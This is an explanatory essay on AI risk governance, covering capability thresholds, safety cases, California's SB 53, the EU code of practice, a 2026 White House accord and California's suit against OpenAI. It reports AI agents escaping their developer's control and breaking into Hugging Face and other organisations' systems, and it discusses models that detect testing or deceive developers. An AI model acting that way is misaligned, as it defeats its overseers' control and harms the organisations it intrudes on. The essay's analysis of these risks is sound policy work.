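Without a reliable estimate, developers mostly decide using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. A threshold needs a stated ability, a test for it and a set of safeguards required if the model has it. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, one stated ability is giving people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. If tests indicate that a model can do this, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At a higher level of ability, OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

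Nobody can estimate well how likely a man-made pandemic is, so this approach replaces that question with one that researchers can at least investigate. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing such risks, although most efforts of this kind are still voluntary.

A developer also has to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. In 2025 several developers added safeguards against biological misuse after such a result. A company that waited for proof of danger would have released the same models without them. A model can also cross a threshold between tests. If the threshold is a 30% success rate on a dangerous task, and the model's rate rises from 10% to 40% between two rounds of testing, the model may spend months above the threshold before anyone knows.

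### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators could choose their own precautions if they showed that they had found and dealt with the main dangers. This approach suits AI because regulators don't yet know which precautions to prescribe.

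A developer can argue that a fairly weak model is unable to do serious harm. For example, it might say that making a pathogen requires certain skills, that its test tasks are easier than the real work, and that the model failed those tasks even when experts tried to get its best performance. The argument fails if the experts missed a better way of using the model. It also becomes harder to make as models improve. METR, for example, could not establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities with its hardest software tasks.

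A developer that can't argue that its model is incapable of causing harm has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a hypothetical developer pays experts to attack its safeguards and records how much effort the attacks take. It uses the results to estimate how many real attackers would be deterred and how much harm would remain.

Suppose 20 people a year would try to make a pathogen with a model's help, and unrestricted access would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. That would add an average of 0.2 successes a year. If safeguards prevent 95% of these, 0.01 a year remain, or about one a century. If someone then publishes a way around the filters and the safeguards prevent only half, the figure rises to one a decade. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring and revise its safety case after release.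 It also has to guess how many people would try, because no test of the model can measure this.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) says that developers of more powerful systems may eventually have to argue that a system is trustworthy even though it could cause a catastrophe. This is especially difficult if the system can detect when it is being tested, because good behaviour in tests is then weaker evidence that it is trustworthy.

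A safety case can also fail because the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the type had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible had treated the case as paperwork, assuming that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI developer that is eager to release a product may make a similar mistake, so it helps if an outsider checks its safety case.

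### Three sets of rules

Governments have started to write parts of this system into rules. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts a number on catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

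- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their thresholds and their methods of assessing risk, follow what they have published, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the law doesn't give the state power to block a release.

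The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, in the EU sense, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. For such models, developers must always assess the four risks the code names, including offensive hacking and loss of control. Developers define levels of risk by what a model can do, explain which levels they would accept, and send regulators a report, similar to a safety case, justifying their decision to release the model.

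Both sets of rules use the number of training calculations as a trigger because a developer can count them in advance, but that number is a poor measure of ability. If better methods halved the calculations needed for a given ability every eight months, then about 27 months later a model could match one trained with 10^26 calculations using only 10^25, and it would fall outside California's law.

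The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, creates no new legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

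Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

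| | SB 53 | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | State law | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary pledge |
| Measure of severe harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Four named risks, with no fixed number | None |
| Misuse | Help with weapons | Help with weapons, hacking, manipulation | Cyber, biological and chemical risks |
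| Accidents | Serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight; escape from control | Loss of control | Unintended hacking; poor alignment |
| Systemic risk from wide deployment | Not covered | Not among the four named risks | Not covered |

SB 53 excludes most systemic harm because it covers only harm from a single incident. A million job losses spread over five years would not count, however large the total loss. Developers following the EU code should also look for other large-scale risks, but a developer can assess only its own models, so bodies such as central banks and labour ministries are mainly responsible for risks from wide deployment. Rules for developers can still reduce the pressure to rush if they bind every competitor, unlike a voluntary pledge by six companies.

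### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than AI agents. Nuisance law lets a court order the removal of a continuing danger to the public, such as a polluted site, so the state can act before anyone dies.

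The attack was an accident, but the state argues that OpenAI is to blame. It alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous, removed their protections and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The Attorney General of California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Much of the argument is about what the company knew and which precautions it took, as in an ordinary negligence case, so the judge won't need an estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity.

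The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Losing control" is evidently meant loosely, since people regained control after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Disclosures by other laboratories give this some support. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident. But if such incidents are common, it is harder to argue that nobody could have expected one.

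California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged conduct and repay people who lost money. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, one defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million users misled about safety as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

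The case also shows the limits of relying on courts. California filed its suit four months after the attack, and OpenAI could replace its models several times before a verdict. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, while the company says it has cooperated. SB 53's reporting rules might not have helped much. They cover a loss of control that injures or kills someone, but nobody was injured or killed in this one. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

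### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A government can sometimes avoid the dilemma by calculating how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. Suppose a testing requirement costs £200 million a year and would halve the chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe. It pays for itself if the yearly chance p satisfies

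0.5 × p × £1 trillion > £200 million

which means any p above 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Experts who put the chance at 0.1% and at 10% disagree by a factor of 100, but both should support the rule. If the rule would reduce the chance by only 1%, however, p would have to exceed 2%, and their disagreement would matter again. How well a measure works can therefore be as important as how likely the catastrophe is.

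The best argument for caution about early rules is that they can miss later risks and stay in force too long. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of self-propelled road vehicles, and Parliament did not drop the requirement until 1896. A law written in 2023 to control what chatbots tell people might have done nothing about agents that break into other companies' computers. But laws can be made easier to revise. SB 53 requires a state department to advise every year, starting in 2027, on whether the law's definitions need updating. Waiting for more evidence is also risky, because in the worst case that evidence would come from the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent.

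Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to share this caution. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported laws such as SB 53, which require developers to disclose information. Amodei now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

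The proposal is modelled on aviation. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to meet security standards and report incidents promptly. The strongest argument for making these rules mandatory is that they would bind companies that would otherwise gain by neglecting safety, and would apply before anyone is hurt.

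However, a power to block releases depends on tests that can miss dangerous abilities or give misleading results if a model detects that it is being tested. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The proposed security standards might have helped if they covered testing inside the company. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because large developers can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

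Kapoor and colleagues put less weight on controlling models. They expect highly capable systems to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which making models safe is only one. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected of these defences, and that institutions need serious reform.

A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is better protected whether a criminal, a misaligned agent or a faulty update shuts them down, so its managers don't need to know which is most likely. Resilience also helps with some systemic risks that the three sets of rules barely address, such as many hospitals' dependence on one supplier.

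But this approach depends partly on having time to reform institutions, which takes years. Kapoor and colleagues cite a test in which expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, which suggests that agents were not yet ready to automate open-ended research. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests there may be less time. Resilience also works only if society survives the harm and can recover, so it offers little protection against a permanent loss of control.

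### Whether attention to advanced AI crowds out present harms

A government could adopt parts of all these proposals, but it has limited money, staff and time in parliament. Some critics fear that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. A *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), argued that such warnings also let technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

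Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried each group was about different risks.

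Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Because the experiments used a large sample and random assignment, they are good evidence that reading such headlines doesn't simply replace worry about immediate harms with worry about catastrophe.

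The experiments did not test what happens when people have to choose between risks. A reader can worry about both biased hiring software and a future pandemic, but a regulator that assigns seven of its ten inspectors to advanced models has only three left for everything else. The experiments also did not measure budgets, legislation, ministers' attention or the effect of hearing the same warnings for years.

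Existing rules don't show whether concern about advanced AI displaces concern about present harms. SB 53 and the Accord concentrate on severe harm, as the critics would expect. But other parts of the EU's AI Act cover present uses such as software that screens job applicants, and Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users when California filed its case. Some measures also address both concerns. An incident-reporting system can record a wrong dose of medicine as well as an escaped agent, if lawmakers define incidents broadly enough. Researchers could test for displacement by checking whether agencies that set up teams for advanced AI then assigned fewer people to fraud and discrimination than similar agencies that did not.
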